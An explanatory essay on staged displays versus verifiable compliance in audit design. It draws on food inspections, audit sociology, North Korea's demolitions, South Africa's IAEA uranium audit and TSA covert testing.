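# Staged Demonstrations and Verifiable Compliance in Safety Regulation and Audit Design

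## What a display can prove and what an audit adds

Safety regulation depends on observers who are absent most of the time. A regulator, customer or neighbouring state that wants to know whether a company, agency or government is keeping a rule usually has to judge from what it is shown, such as a plant tour, a demolition in front of cameras, a certificate or a signed pledge. Audit design means deciding what else to ask for, who does the checking and who pays for it, how much warning the site gets, and whether the evidence comes from the site's own files or from a source the site has no access to. These questions are decades old in food hygiene, accounting and arms control, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now face them too.

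A restaurant owner asks the health department to inspect on Thursday, when trade is slow. On Wednesday night the staff scrub the floor, throw out the old chicken and invent six weeks of missing fridge temperatures. On Thursday the owner walks the inspector round. The tour is a *staged display*, a demonstration of safety or enforcement in which the party being judged chooses the time, place and content. An agency that wants the public to see it acting can stage one too. The scrubbing and the invented temperatures are *performed compliance*, conduct or paperwork that satisfies an observer even though the rule is broken when nobody is looking. *Verifiable compliance* is compliance that someone independent can check with evidence the *auditee* (the company, site or government under audit) does not control, such as readings from a sealed thermometer that reports directly to the health department.

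People call a false front a Potemkin village, after Grigory Potemkin, the Russian governor who supposedly lined the Dnieper with portable settlements to impress Catherine the Great when she travelled there in 1787. The story is largely legend. Georg von Helbig, the Saxon diplomat who published it ten years later, had not made the journey and relied on court rumour. Historians who went back to letters and memoirs concluded that Potemkin decorated existing towns and did so openly. A staged display, then, need not be a lie, but a kitchen that is spotless all year looks the same at an inspection as one that was filthy two days earlier.

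The terms inspection, audit, certification and evaluation overlap in ordinary use. An inspection compares the state of a site at one moment with a rule. An audit tests a claim, often about a whole year, by what the London School of Economics describes as gathering, evaluating and presenting evidence. Certification is a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, and other people rely on it without seeing the evidence. An evaluation measures what something does or how well it does it, whether or not any rule applies. A single visit can begin as one of these and end up serving as another. According to Los Angeles County Public Health's *Restaurant and Retail Food Inspections*, the inspector finishes by posting or updating a grade card. Customers may then read that card as a certificate for months.

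### How far a display should move an observer

A display is evidence only so far as a non-complier would find it hard to produce. The arithmetic behind this is Bayes's rule, which is simplest in odds:

odds of compliance afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of compliers who can produce the display ÷ share of non-compliers who can produce it)

Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident of compliance and watches a staged display that 99% of compliers and 90% of non-compliers could put on. These percentages, like all those in the table, are invented for illustration. The ratio is 1.1, so confidence rises to about 52%. Suppose the observer instead uses a *covert test*, in which an authorised tester tries to defeat a safeguard without warning the people who operate it. In the kitchen example, a health officer dressed as a delivery driver might bring a crate of warm fish that the staff ought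 to refuse. If 95% of compliers and 20% of non-compliers would pass, the ratio is 4.75 and a pass raises confidence from 50% to about 83%.

| Invented example, starting from 50% | Compliers who pass | Non-compliers who pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged display | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Covert test | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

In the last column, a botched display is nearly as damning as a failed covert test, because almost any complier can stage a successful one. But with these numbers only about one display in eighteen goes wrong, compared with more than four covert tests in ten, so an observer who relies on displays will hardly ever learn anything.

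A second tour of the kitchen adds almost nothing, since an owner who could stage the first can stage the second. Two covert tests on different days, if the results are independent, raise confidence from 50% to about 96%, so how many tests an auditor needs is a question of sample size. The result also depends on the observer's prior confidence. An observer who starts at 20% ends at 22% after the display and at 54%, only slightly better than even, after one covert test.

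Advance warning affects the results of real inspections, though not everywhere. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, a Finnish study, found that pre-announced inspections were 1.3 times likelier to end in the top grade, A, and that unannounced ones were 2.4 times likelier to end in a C or D. Some of that gap could arise because inspectors prefer to make unannounced visits to plants they already distrust. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, partly addressed this problem by comparing inspections of the same Las Vegas food establishments. They received 21% more demerits and 31% more citations for critical violations in surprise inspections than when the inspector had visited another establishment first, which could have alerted them.

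A Danish trial found that unannounced hospital accreditation surveys were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the protocol for an Australian study. Australia nonetheless began requiring short-notice assessments in all its hospitals after its own trial in 2017. One plausible reading of the Danish result is that surprise helps only where the auditee could have changed the evidence during the notice period. Hospital staff could clean a floor in that time, but they could not retrain a surgical department or rewrite its infection record, at least not without leaving traces. If that is right, it is useful to ask of any announced inspection what a determined non-complier could fix before the date.

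### When cheating pays

Evidence gives an observer grounds for belief, but it also changes what the auditee does only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the saving from cheating. Economists of law enforcement use roughly this condition.

Suppose the restaurant saves $8,000 a year by neglecting its cold store, and the fine is $20,000 (invented figures again). Cheating stops being profitable once the yearly chance of detection passes 40%. That chance is the probability that an inspector comes multiplied by the probability that the inspector then finds the violation. If a visit is announced every year and the owner can hide the problem nineteen times out of twenty, the expected fine is 5% of $20,000, or $1,000, which is too low to deter the owner. Unannounced visits in only half of all years, each catching the problem nine times out of ten, raise the expected fine to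 $9,000, which is enough to deter the owner with half as many inspections. Makofske describes the underlying worry that firms may comply only when they believe an inspection is likely.

The condition is a simplification because it assumes an owner who weighs gains and losses calmly and can pay the penalty. A restaurant that would go bankrupt over a $20,000 fine has little more to fear from one of $200,000, so beyond some point only better detection will help. A violation also counts as detected only if the finding reaches somebody who can impose the penalty. If an auditor sees the broken cold store but leaves it out of the report, the owner has no more incentive to fix it than if the auditor had missed it.

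### Why displays persist

If staged displays carry so little information, it is puzzling that so many people put them on and so many others accept them. The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the phrase "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer but do little to make them safer, though the phrase doesn't explain why the displays are so common. Sociologists and accounting scholars have offered explanations, and they disagree about how much harm the displays do.

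In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) describe a gap between an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and written policies) and what its staff do all day. They argue that every modern society shares beliefs about what a proper organisation has, such as a safety department or a personnel office. They call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted whether or not they help the work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival. One of their examples is a No Smoking sign, which a building's owner needs to escape a charge of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces it.

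The adopted structures then interfere with the work, because general rules fit particular jobs badly and rules from different sources conflict. So the organisation *decouples* the structures from the work, keeping them for show while staff sort out the work informally. Inspection would expose the gap, so Meyer and Rowan expect such organisations to keep inspection to a minimum and turn what remains into ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees help by accepting credentials at face value, partly because good faith is a more stable arrangement than control.

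This explanation works best where nobody can easily judge the output. Meyer and Rowan observe that customers and governments can examine a car and discredit it, whereas a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. Safety is mostly like the graduate, since an accident that did not happen leaves nothing to examine. It is unclear how far the account holds and whether ceremony is bad. The paper is theoretical. Meyer and Rowan support their propositions with illustrations and end with studies that others might run, such as one on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. They also take no position on overall effectiveness. They argue that confidence, which they call "in no way fraudulent", can commit staff to making things work backstage. An auditor who finds that a safety manual has little to do with the work on the shop floor has therefore found decoupling,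 but still has to find out whether the work is safe.

Meyer and Rowan treat inspection as a threat to the ceremony, whereas Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes checking that has itself become a ceremony. Power, a professor of accounting at LSE, wanted to explain why auditing had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and why people came to expect more of audits than audits can deliver. Part of his explanation is that auditors shifted from examining practice to examining the auditee's own systems for monitoring itself. In the kitchen, such an auditor reads the temperature log and never opens the fridge. Organisations respond by making themselves auditable, which is easier than doing the job well. In *In checking, we trust*, a review of the book, Vernon Bogdanor found it hard to disagree with Power's conclusion that the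 growth of auditing was unlikely to bring more transparency or democracy.

Josephine Maltby disputed the argument as Power had made it in a 1994 paper. In *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby (2007) objects that he never defines audit, so that the audit of a bank and a school project on the contents of lunchboxes count as the same thing. She objects more seriously to his account of who benefits when an audit delivers less assurance than the public expects. In that account, auditors collect fees that match the high expectations, and regulators get the appearance of supervision. Maltby points out that it omits the employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if the auditors had warned them. As a counterexample to the idea that audit is all ritual, she cites a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that disclosed lethal dangers for Nike workers in Vietnam, in a report that she says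 the company itself had commissioned and paid for.

Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, addresses three criticisms of his work: that he wrote mainly about Britain, that he "sampled on the dependent variable" (he picked cases where audit had already taken hold, which cannot show how often it does), and that he gave no mechanism for why the effects last. He later answered the third with a model of the audit trail, in which routinely producing checkable records shapes people until they do it as a matter of course. The sampling criticism seems the most damaging for anyone drawing lessons about design. If every audit decayed into ritual, its design would hardly matter, but the Nike report suggests that some audits do not.

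Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines organisations that have to promise something nobody knows how to do. The US Postal Service had a plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, including lines of succession for dead managers. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters. Oil companies promised to collect 10 million gallons spilled at sea, and regulators tried to persuade the public that everyone could leave crowded Long Island after a reactor accident. Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents", whose purpose is to convince audiences that a dangerous system is under control. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, notes that planners make them persuasive by likening a rare catastrophe to a familiar emergency. An electricity company, for example, adapts its storm plan to a reactor meltdown, which makes an unknown danger look like an acceptable risk. The plans emerge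 from conflicts among companies, agencies, courts and protest groups, so no single schemer need be responsible. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends the idea to post-disaster reports, many of which exist to prove that somebody in authority has "done something".

Clarke's account is weakest on whether fantasy documents do any damage. Guillén complains that the book sometimes treats them as having no effect on daily routines, and sometimes as a cause of danger because people who believe in the plan become less vigilant and stop learning. Guillén suspects that the second view is correct but thinks the book does not settle it. Clarke accepts that realistic planning has reduced the harm in several disasters. But a realistic plan and a fantasy can read alike, so the text is poor evidence of which one an organisation has. An unannounced drill would be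 much harder to fake.

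## North Korea's televised demolitions and South Africa's inspected disarmament

Nuclear disarmament is among the hardest things to audit, because a sovereign state can refuse entry and a bomb may need only enough uranium to fit in a suitcase. North Korea has twice blown up part of its nuclear complex in front of invited news crews. South Africa built a small arsenal, dismantled it in secret and then opened its uranium records to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' declarations of nuclear material. In 1992 the agency was examining both countries' first declarations, and it reached opposite conclusions about them.

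### The cooling tower at Yongbyon

North Korea produced its plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon, 96 kilometres north of Pyongyang. In talks with five other countries, it had agreed to shut down and disable the reactor in return for aid and political concessions. On 26 June 2008 it handed over a declaration of its nuclear activities. At 5:10 the next afternoon it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of journalists and diplomats, according to the Associated Press' *North Korea destroys reactor tower* (2008). The Korea Times' *N. Korea Destroys Reactor Cooling Tower* (2008) put the number of invited foreign journalists at about 16. Sung Kim, the US State Department's leading Korea expert, attended in a suit. Lewis (2008), in *Bang!*, noticed American technicians from the disablement team near Kim in T-shirts. The intended audience was abroad, since North Korean state television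 did not show the blast (PBS, 2008).

The footage showed that the tower was gone, but observers disagreed from the start about how much that mattered. In a New York Times report, *North Korea Destroys Tower at Nuclear Site*, Choe (2008) described the tower as technically insignificant and fairly easy to rebuild. Experts consulted by CNN and quoted by the Foreign Policy Association thought it was critical to the reactor and expected rebuilding to take at least a year. Both views may be partly right, because a reactor has to shed its heat but a tower is only one way to do it. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) lists signs that the same reactor was running, including the discharge of cooling water.

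The demolition also deprived outsiders of a source of evidence. According to Daily NK, a news site that covers North Korea, the United States had watched by satellite for steam from the tower, which meant that the reactor was on. Analysts now have to look for warm water instead.

The blast did not affect the plutonium that North Korea had already separated, and the country's declaration the day before gave no account of its weapons. The better evidence in 2008 came from IAEA inspectors, who had been at Yongbyon continuously since July 2007 to check that sealed facilities stayed shut. They left in April 2009, ten months after the demolition, and the agency has had no access to the country since.

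### The tunnels at Punggye-ri

North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests under the mountains at Punggye-ri, in the northeast. On 24 May 2018, it closed three tunnels there in a series of explosions over several hours, according to DW's *North Korea blows up tunnels at nuclear test site* (2018). NK News' *North Korea’s controlled demolition at Punggye-ri* reports that more than 20 foreign journalists attended. They watched from about 500 metres away. Satellite images in 38 North's *The Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destroyed* (2018) show some of the preparations. In the days before the explosions, workers levelled the ground in front of the North Portal, put up a small white shed, probably for the visitors to rest in, and planted bushes on the heap of excavated rock.

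The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Reports Nuclear Test Site Closure* pointed out that North Korea invited nobody trained to inspect the site. North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Institute announced that the explosions had collapsed all the tunnels and closed their entrances. A reporter watching from half a kilometre away cannot tell whether ten metres of tunnel have collapsed or a thousand. Analysts who later reviewed the ground footage for 38 North's *More Potential Questions About the Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destruction* (2018) could confirm only that the entrances were sealed. They thought the branches inside were probably intact, and that North Korea might regain the South and West tunnels if it was willing to do major excavation.

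According to the IAEA, North Korea began excavating at Adit 3, the South Portal, in early March 2022 and had possibly finished by May. IAEA reports refer to the 2018 event as a "partial demolition". North Korea also restored the road to the West tunnel in 2022. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026), a response to the IAEA's latest annual report, the site was still ready to support a test in September 2026.

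It is harder to say whether the explosions also destroyed evidence. Oh's *Experts' views on explosion of tunnels at Punggye-ri nuclear test site* reported that South Korean experts disagreed at the time over whether the explosions were a show of sincerity or a removal of evidence. Debris in a test tunnel can help a laboratory work out what a device was made of, and damage to the rock can help show how powerful it was. Rubble at the entrance leaves that evidence in place but makes it inaccessible. The satellite images also show that North Korea blew up a building near the North Portal that 38 North said was probably used for measurement and recording. Nobody outside the country knows what it contained, or whether staff had emptied it first.

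### What neither demolition touched

A bomb can use plutonium from a reactor or highly enriched uranium, which has a raised share of the isotope U-235. North Korea's uranium enrichment kept growing after both events. In August 2025 the IAEA reported a new building at Yongbyon that resembled a known enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*. Satellite images could show its roof and walls but not its contents. In June 2026 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring an enrichment plant. The IAEA matched them to the satellite images and concluded that the building was a second enrichment facility with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, as ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reported. This staged display was informative because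 the agency could compare it with images that North Korea had not supplied.

The verification group VERTIC estimates that North Korea's plants, including this one, could make about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). Without inspectors, any such figure depends on assumptions about the machines inside. VERTIC's estimate also predates a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant. The IAEA's director general told his board on 18 November that builders had started the extension in mid-September 2026 and finished its exterior by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

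### Correctness and completeness

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, having already dismantled its nuclear weapons. The treaty required it to account for its nuclear material but not to disclose past weapons work, and the government kept that work secret, partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq. In September the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material and installations was complete. Inspectors spent more than a year auditing uranium from a weapons programme that the government had not disclosed.

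A declaration is *correct* if everything on it is as described and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Correctness is easier to check because the inspector knows where to look. Suppose a state declares 200 canisters of uranium and has falsified the labels on 20 of them. An inspector who analyses 30 canisters at random has only about a 3% chance of missing all the falsified ones. But sampling from the list cannot reveal a 201st canister in an undeclared shed, and the inspector cannot search every shed in the country.

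A material balance partly solves this problem. Uranium that enters a plant either leaves as product or waste or stays in the pipes. An auditor who knows how much went in can therefore work out how much there should be, including any the state has left off its list.

A hypothetical enrichment plant has processed 100,000 kg of natural uranium, of which about 0.711%, or 711 kg, was U-235. The operator declares 400 kg of product enriched to 90%, which contains 360 kg of U-235. The remaining 99,600 kg left the plant as waste, called depleted uranium. According to the operator's records, this waste was 0.35% U-235, or 348.6 kg. The total is 708.6 kg, so only 2.4 kg is missing. But this result depends on the operator's measurement of the waste, which may have been careless.

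| True U-235 share in the waste | U-235 in the waste | U-235 unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 328.7 kg | 22.3 kg |
| 0.35% | 348.6 kg | 2.4 kg |
| 0.37% | 368.5 kg | −17.5 kg |

An error of 0.02 percentage points makes the difference between an account that balances and one with room for about 25 kg of undeclared weapon-grade uranium. That amount contains slightly less U-235 than the 25 kg the IAEA uses as its planning figure for one bomb. In the bottom row, more U-235 appears to come out than went in, which is impossible, so one of the measurements must be wrong. The least valuable material in the plant creates most of the doubt because there is so much of it.

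### How the IAEA tested South Africa's account

The inspectors started with records, and South Africa first offered them the operating logs of its Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had produced the highly enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team considered these insufficient and also obtained the plant's accounts and electricity consumption, the records of a second enrichment plant, the history of uranium imports, and the operator's yearly figures for missing material. Safeguards rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of the records the team received went back to the mid-1970s. The team made random checks across the whole set and examined in detail the periods when production had fluctuated.

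Asking for so many kinds of record makes forgery difficult. To hide some product, an official would have to alter the product register, the feed register, the log of running machines and the electricity figures so that they all still agreed over fifteen years. The inspectors found the records consistent with each other and with the declared production. However, the electricity figures began in 1980, so the inspectors could not use them to check the first 19 months of highly enriched uranium production, from January 1978 until a breakdown in August 1979.

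The team then calculated the U-235 balance and found an "apparent discrepancy" at both enrichment plants. The agency's report does not give the size of either. The likely explanation, given in the table above, was that the plant's managers had put a low financial value on depleted uranium and had never set up a formal programme for measuring it. This is believable, though a state with something to hide would offer the same excuse. The inspectors had many samples of enriched and depleted uranium analysed in laboratories. They also excluded the operator's figures for missing material from their calculation because they thought them too uncertain.

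They then visited sites, including some that the agency had chosen itself. One was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. The team found a corrugated metal building there, about 20 metres wide, which its hosts described as a store and workshop, and took environmental samples in and around it. It reported no evidence of a nuclear test at the site. That was accurate, but South Africa had drilled shafts there in the 1970s for underground tests. It never used them, and sampling can detect an explosion much more easily than a plan for one.

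The team also interviewed officials of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation in five rounds of meetings between December 1991 and August 1992, three in South Africa and two in Vienna. The officials could explain a dip in output or a missing piece of equipment, and the inspectors could then check the explanation against the logs. Finally, South Africa granted access to every location the inspectors asked to see and promised to continue doing so. But it withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect the identity of the suppliers.

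In September 1992 the IAEA said it had found "no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. Six months later, on 24 March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, by three IAEA officials (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), describes how the agency then added weapons experts to its team and widened the team's task to cover the former weapons programme.

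The 1992 report contains no hint of the weapons, although some inspectors had suspected a weapons programme because South Africa was storing a large amount of weapon-grade uranium metal. This omission does not necessarily make the report a failure, because the agency's assignment was to account for the material and the installations. According to South Africa, the inventory already included the uranium from the dismantled devices. If so, South Africa's announcement explained what the uranium had been for without adding any to the total. A material balance can work even when the auditee is lying about its purposes, provided that it is truthful about quantities or cannot falsify them consistently.

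### What remained uncertain

The discrepancies in the balance and the missing shipping papers left some doubt about quantities, and there was also doubt about the devices themselves because no outsider had watched South Africa take them apart. When inspectors asked about them, South Africa said it had already destroyed all the components, drawings and computer software, according to NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023). That kept the designs from spreading but removed the most direct way of checking how many devices there had been. NonPro Archive counts six, while von Baeckmann and colleagues count seven. The usual explanation is that the seventh was unfinished.

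The IAEA has never claimed to have proved that South Africa's declaration was complete. Its finding of "no evidence of incompleteness" is a weaker statement, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was. North Korea cut such a search short. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and, as in South Africa, inspectors found that the first declaration did not match their measurements. They asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. On 1 April 1993, eight days after de Klerk's speech, the IAEA's board found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no material to weapons. More than thirty years later, the agency still cannot vouch for the correctness or completeness of North Korea's declarations.

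The comparison somewhat overstates how much the method can achieve. South Africa had given up its weapons before the inspectors arrived and wanted other countries to believe it. The audit gave it a way to make the claim credible. It is much less clear that any audit design would have persuaded North Korea to open the two sites.

### The demolitions as political signals

Supporters can defend the demolitions without claiming that they verified anything. The 2008 agreement worked "action for action", with each side taking steps in return for the other's. World Nuclear News' *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished* (2008) reports that after North Korea's declaration, the United States lifted some trade restrictions and began removing the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Politicians have to defend such concessions at home, and a collapsing tower is easier to point to than a uranium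 balance. Sung Kim said at the site that the demolition put the parties "in a good position to move into the next phase", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *N. Korea destroys reactor tower*. A series of small steps can also build confidence between governments that would never agree to a large one.

Demolishing the tower, though, was weak evidence that North Korea intended to disarm. The country gave up a concrete shell attached to a reactor that it had already shut down, and received concessions that it had sought for years. It gave up more at Punggye-ri, but only after six tests, when it may have learned most of what it needed. A government that meant to keep its weapons could have carried out either demolition, and North Korea did keep its weapons.

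So far, the demolition has been more reliable as a signal that North Korea would pause testing than as a way of disabling the site. NK News judged in 2018 that a return to testing was unlikely, and North Korea has not conducted a nuclear test since 2017. The demolition can hardly be the reason, since the site has been ready again for years. It may have been an honest announcement of a pause that North Korea wanted for other reasons.

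Reversibility depends partly on time and money, and partly on whether outsiders would notice. By the IAEA's dates, the digging at Adit 3 took about three months at most. Excavation at a known test site shows up on satellite images, so sealing the tunnels at least provided some warning. The demolition at Yongbyon had the opposite effect because it removed the steam that had revealed the reactor was operating.

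South Africa took steps that were much harder to undo, though less suited to television. It removed the sections of the pilot plant that had produced the most highly enriched uranium, and inspectors confirmed the removal. It also planned to dilute some of its remaining stock to below 5% U-235 while IAEA inspectors observed. To make that uranium usable in a bomb again, South Africa would have had to rebuild the enrichment capacity it had removed. Burning the drawings was also irreversible, but it left the inspectors worse off. Inspectors need to measure and copy what is there before anyone destroys it. At Punggye-ri, that would have meant letting specialists into the tunnels with sampling equipment before the charges went off.

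## Airport checkpoints and covert testing in the United States

Unlike North Korea's demolitions, which each took an afternoon at most, an American airport checkpoint is on display all day, and the enforcement agency itself provides the display. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), carries out or oversees passenger screening at about 440 airports. Travellers can see the uniforms, the X-ray machines and the queue, but not how often a weapon gets through. A screener who misses a gun usually does not find out.

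### Security theater at the airport

Many of Bruce Schneier's examples of security theater come from airports. Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, recalls the National Guard troops who stood in terminals after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with no bullets in their guns and no training in checkpoint work. PRI (2008), a US public radio network, gave repeated identity checks as another example in its introduction to an interview with him, since the 2001 hijackers had carried genuine driving licences. Lippard (2006), in *Schneier on security theater*, quotes an essay in which Schneier made the same criticism of no-fly lists, secondary screening and bans on pocket knives and corkscrews. Schneier argued that none of these measures had anything to do with the arrests that had just broken up a major terrorist plot, and that none would have stopped the attack. He credited intelligence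 work and police investigation for the arrests.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because the police stopped the plotters before any checkpoint could, and one plot is little evidence about others. Schneier's definition of security theater also shifted from purpose to effect. In 2007 he meant security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". By 2009, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones (2009), he meant measures that reassure people without improving their security at all. Bag searches introduced to calm the public might still catch guns. The direct way to test whether a checkpoint is theater in the 2009 sense is to try to get something past the screeners.

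### The inspector general's tests

The DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, sends undercover testers through checkpoints posing as passengers and carrying mock weapons or simulated explosives. TSA also runs its own covert tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed that programme in *Aviation Security* (2019). According to the report, a detection means that screeners recognised the item and kept it out of the secure area beyond the checkpoint, so an officer who searches a bag but hands it back with the item still inside has failed.

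In 2015, ABC News reported that the inspector general's testers had got through airport checkpoints 95% of the time (Good Morning America, 2017). Inspector General John Roth told Congress that the secretary of homeland security had summoned TSA's leaders within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results and ordered a plan to correct the failures (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2015). The department then opened a training academy for screeners and changed some procedures.

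The next round, in 2017, covered 20 airports of different sizes. Testers again found weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures, and the inspector general made eight recommendations. Fortune (2017) reported that a source had told ABC the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%. Later rounds by the DHS Office of Inspector General tested access to restricted areas of airports (*Covert testing of access controls to airport secure areas*, 2019) and the screening of checked luggage (*Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening*, 2022). The luggage tests found the same three kinds of weakness. The inspector general returned to checkpoints in an audit issued in November 2025.

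DHS classifies detection rates and the weaknesses that testers identify. It also withholds screening procedures and the results for individual airports as sensitive security information. So the 95% and 80% figures reached the public through the press, without the details needed to interpret them, such as which items the testers carried and how well they hid them. The rise in detection from 5% to 20% between the two rounds could mean that screeners improved or that the 2017 tests were easier. Neither figure is an estimate of the share of all weapons that screeners miss, because the testers were professionals looking for weak points, and a passenger who has forgotten a pistol in a bag is presumably easier to catch.

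TSA had little reason to be shocked by the 2015 test results. Roth told a House subcommittee that the agency's internal tests had produced similar ones, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

### Testing the testers

Some of TSA's other internal tests were less candid. A covert test is useful only if screeners don't know it is coming, and word spreads quickly inside an airport. In 2009, Defense Daily covered an inspector general's finding that a message sent to TSA staff had described two covert testers and their methods. An assistant administrator who had not approved the message tried to recall it within 14 minutes, but he never told the inspector general that it had compromised the tests.

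In 2015 a contractor repeated the covert tests that TSA's local staff had been running at their own airports. This was a *back-check*, a second, independent measurement to test the auditor. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA concluded that its local results had probably overstated performance, partly because airports had trouble keeping the tests secret.

TSA then made the back-check routine. Teams from headquarters ran some of the same scenarios as the local teams, and managers compared the two detection rates. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. The local and headquarters results for checked baggage agreed closely enough to meet TSA's standard, but those for checkpoints did not. From 2018, TSA also counted the size of the gap between the two rates in the annual evaluations of the directors who ran airport security. That gave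 directors a reason to run local tests more honestly, though they could also narrow the gap by letting screeners find out about the headquarters team.

A separate TSA office, called Inspection, had by then redesigned its own tests to prevent leaks. Its teams told the local security director about a test only just before it began. They tested several checkpoints at the same time and left after one round, because they knew of no reliable way to stop news of the test spreading between checkpoints. Testers had to wait a set period before returning to an airport. Statisticians picked the airports at random, and testers presented the item in the same way each time. One scenario involved 280 tests. If screeners had caught the item in half of them (an invented figure, since the real one is classified), the margin of error would have been roughly plus or minus six percentage points, or somewhat more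 if results within an airport tend to be alike.

Good measurement also depends on which scenarios the testers choose. The office that oversaw the local tests chose scenarios by professional judgement and did not consult TSA's risk assessment. That assessment described 20 attack scenarios involving the expedited lanes for pre-approved travellers, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios for 2017 covered those lanes. TSA linked its choice of scenarios to its risk assessments in April 2019. In 2020 it introduced a national programme, Index Testing, after deciding that neither the local nor the headquarters results were reliable enough to describe the country as a whole.

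Covert tests suit some safeguards better than others. For years TSA also posted officers at checkpoints to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and select some for further screening. GAO reviewed this behaviour-detection programme in 2013 and found that people judge deception from behaviour about as well as chance, or slightly better. It recommended that TSA limit the programme's funding until the agency had evidence that the method worked, but DHS disagreed. Covert tests could not easily have settled the disagreement, because a tester who knows that the bomb is fake may not show the fear the officers were looking for. The programme therefore needed other evidence, such as a comparison between passengers selected by officers and passengers chosen at random.

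### From finding to repair

Federal law bars a screener who fails a covert test from performing the tested task until he or she completes remedial training. Retraining helps if the screener was careless, but not if the machine cannot show the item or the procedure never calls for a search. Someone higher up has to address those weaknesses. GAO (2008) found that TSA had no systematic process to ensure that anyone considered its testers' recommendations. TSA set up such a process in 2015, and its Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses. By September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office should begin work.

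In June 2019 the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that TSA had closed one of the eight recommendations it had received from the office in 2017. At the opening of a hearing that month, a House committee chairman complained that auditors' urgent warnings had been "languishing for years" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). Outsiders could measure progress only by whether recommendations had been closed. An agency can start repairs long before it finishes the paperwork, however, so an open recommendation does not prove that nothing has changed at the checkpoint.

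TSA revised the process later in 2019. Within 60 days of receiving a weakness, a committee now has to name the office that will lead the repair and agree on a plan. Managers review every case each quarter, and cases that miss their deadlines go to a group that includes the head of the agency. GAO has since closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented, based largely on charters, guides and memoranda. That was reasonable because it had asked for deadlines and procedures. But GAO's public account of the changes gives no count of the weaknesses TSA has repaired, so an auditor who stopped there would have checked the procedures without checking whether they led to repairs.

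The missing step is a retest, which can be small. Suppose testers got a certain item through 80% of the time, and the owner of the problem says that new equipment has cut this to 20% (invented figures again). Five covert attempts would provide strong evidence about whether the repair worked. Screeners would catch the item at least four times with a probability of about 74% if it had, but less than 1% if nothing had changed. Five attempts at one airport would not show that the repair worked at all 440, and the owner of the repair should not run the retest. But a retest is much cheaper than the survey that found the problem, and it measures whether the repair worked, whereas a recommendation may be closed just because somebody submitted a document.

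On 8 July 2025, DHS began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. It promised shorter waits and said that new technology and multiple layers of security would maintain standards, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). After covert tests for a 2025 audit, the inspector general questioned whether the scanners were ready for the change and sent an urgent warning to Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security. DHS disputes the inspector general's account, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

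The handling of the finding is clearer because the inspector general's letters became public. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes how DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people: seven in the department, three members of Congress, two in the inspector general's office and one in the Executive Office of the President. TSA's leaders were not among them. Federal law and department policy give an agency 90 days to say whether it accepts an audit's findings and what it will do about them. That period ended at the end of January 2026 without a reply. Noem told lawmakers that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but in March the inspector general wrote that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this.

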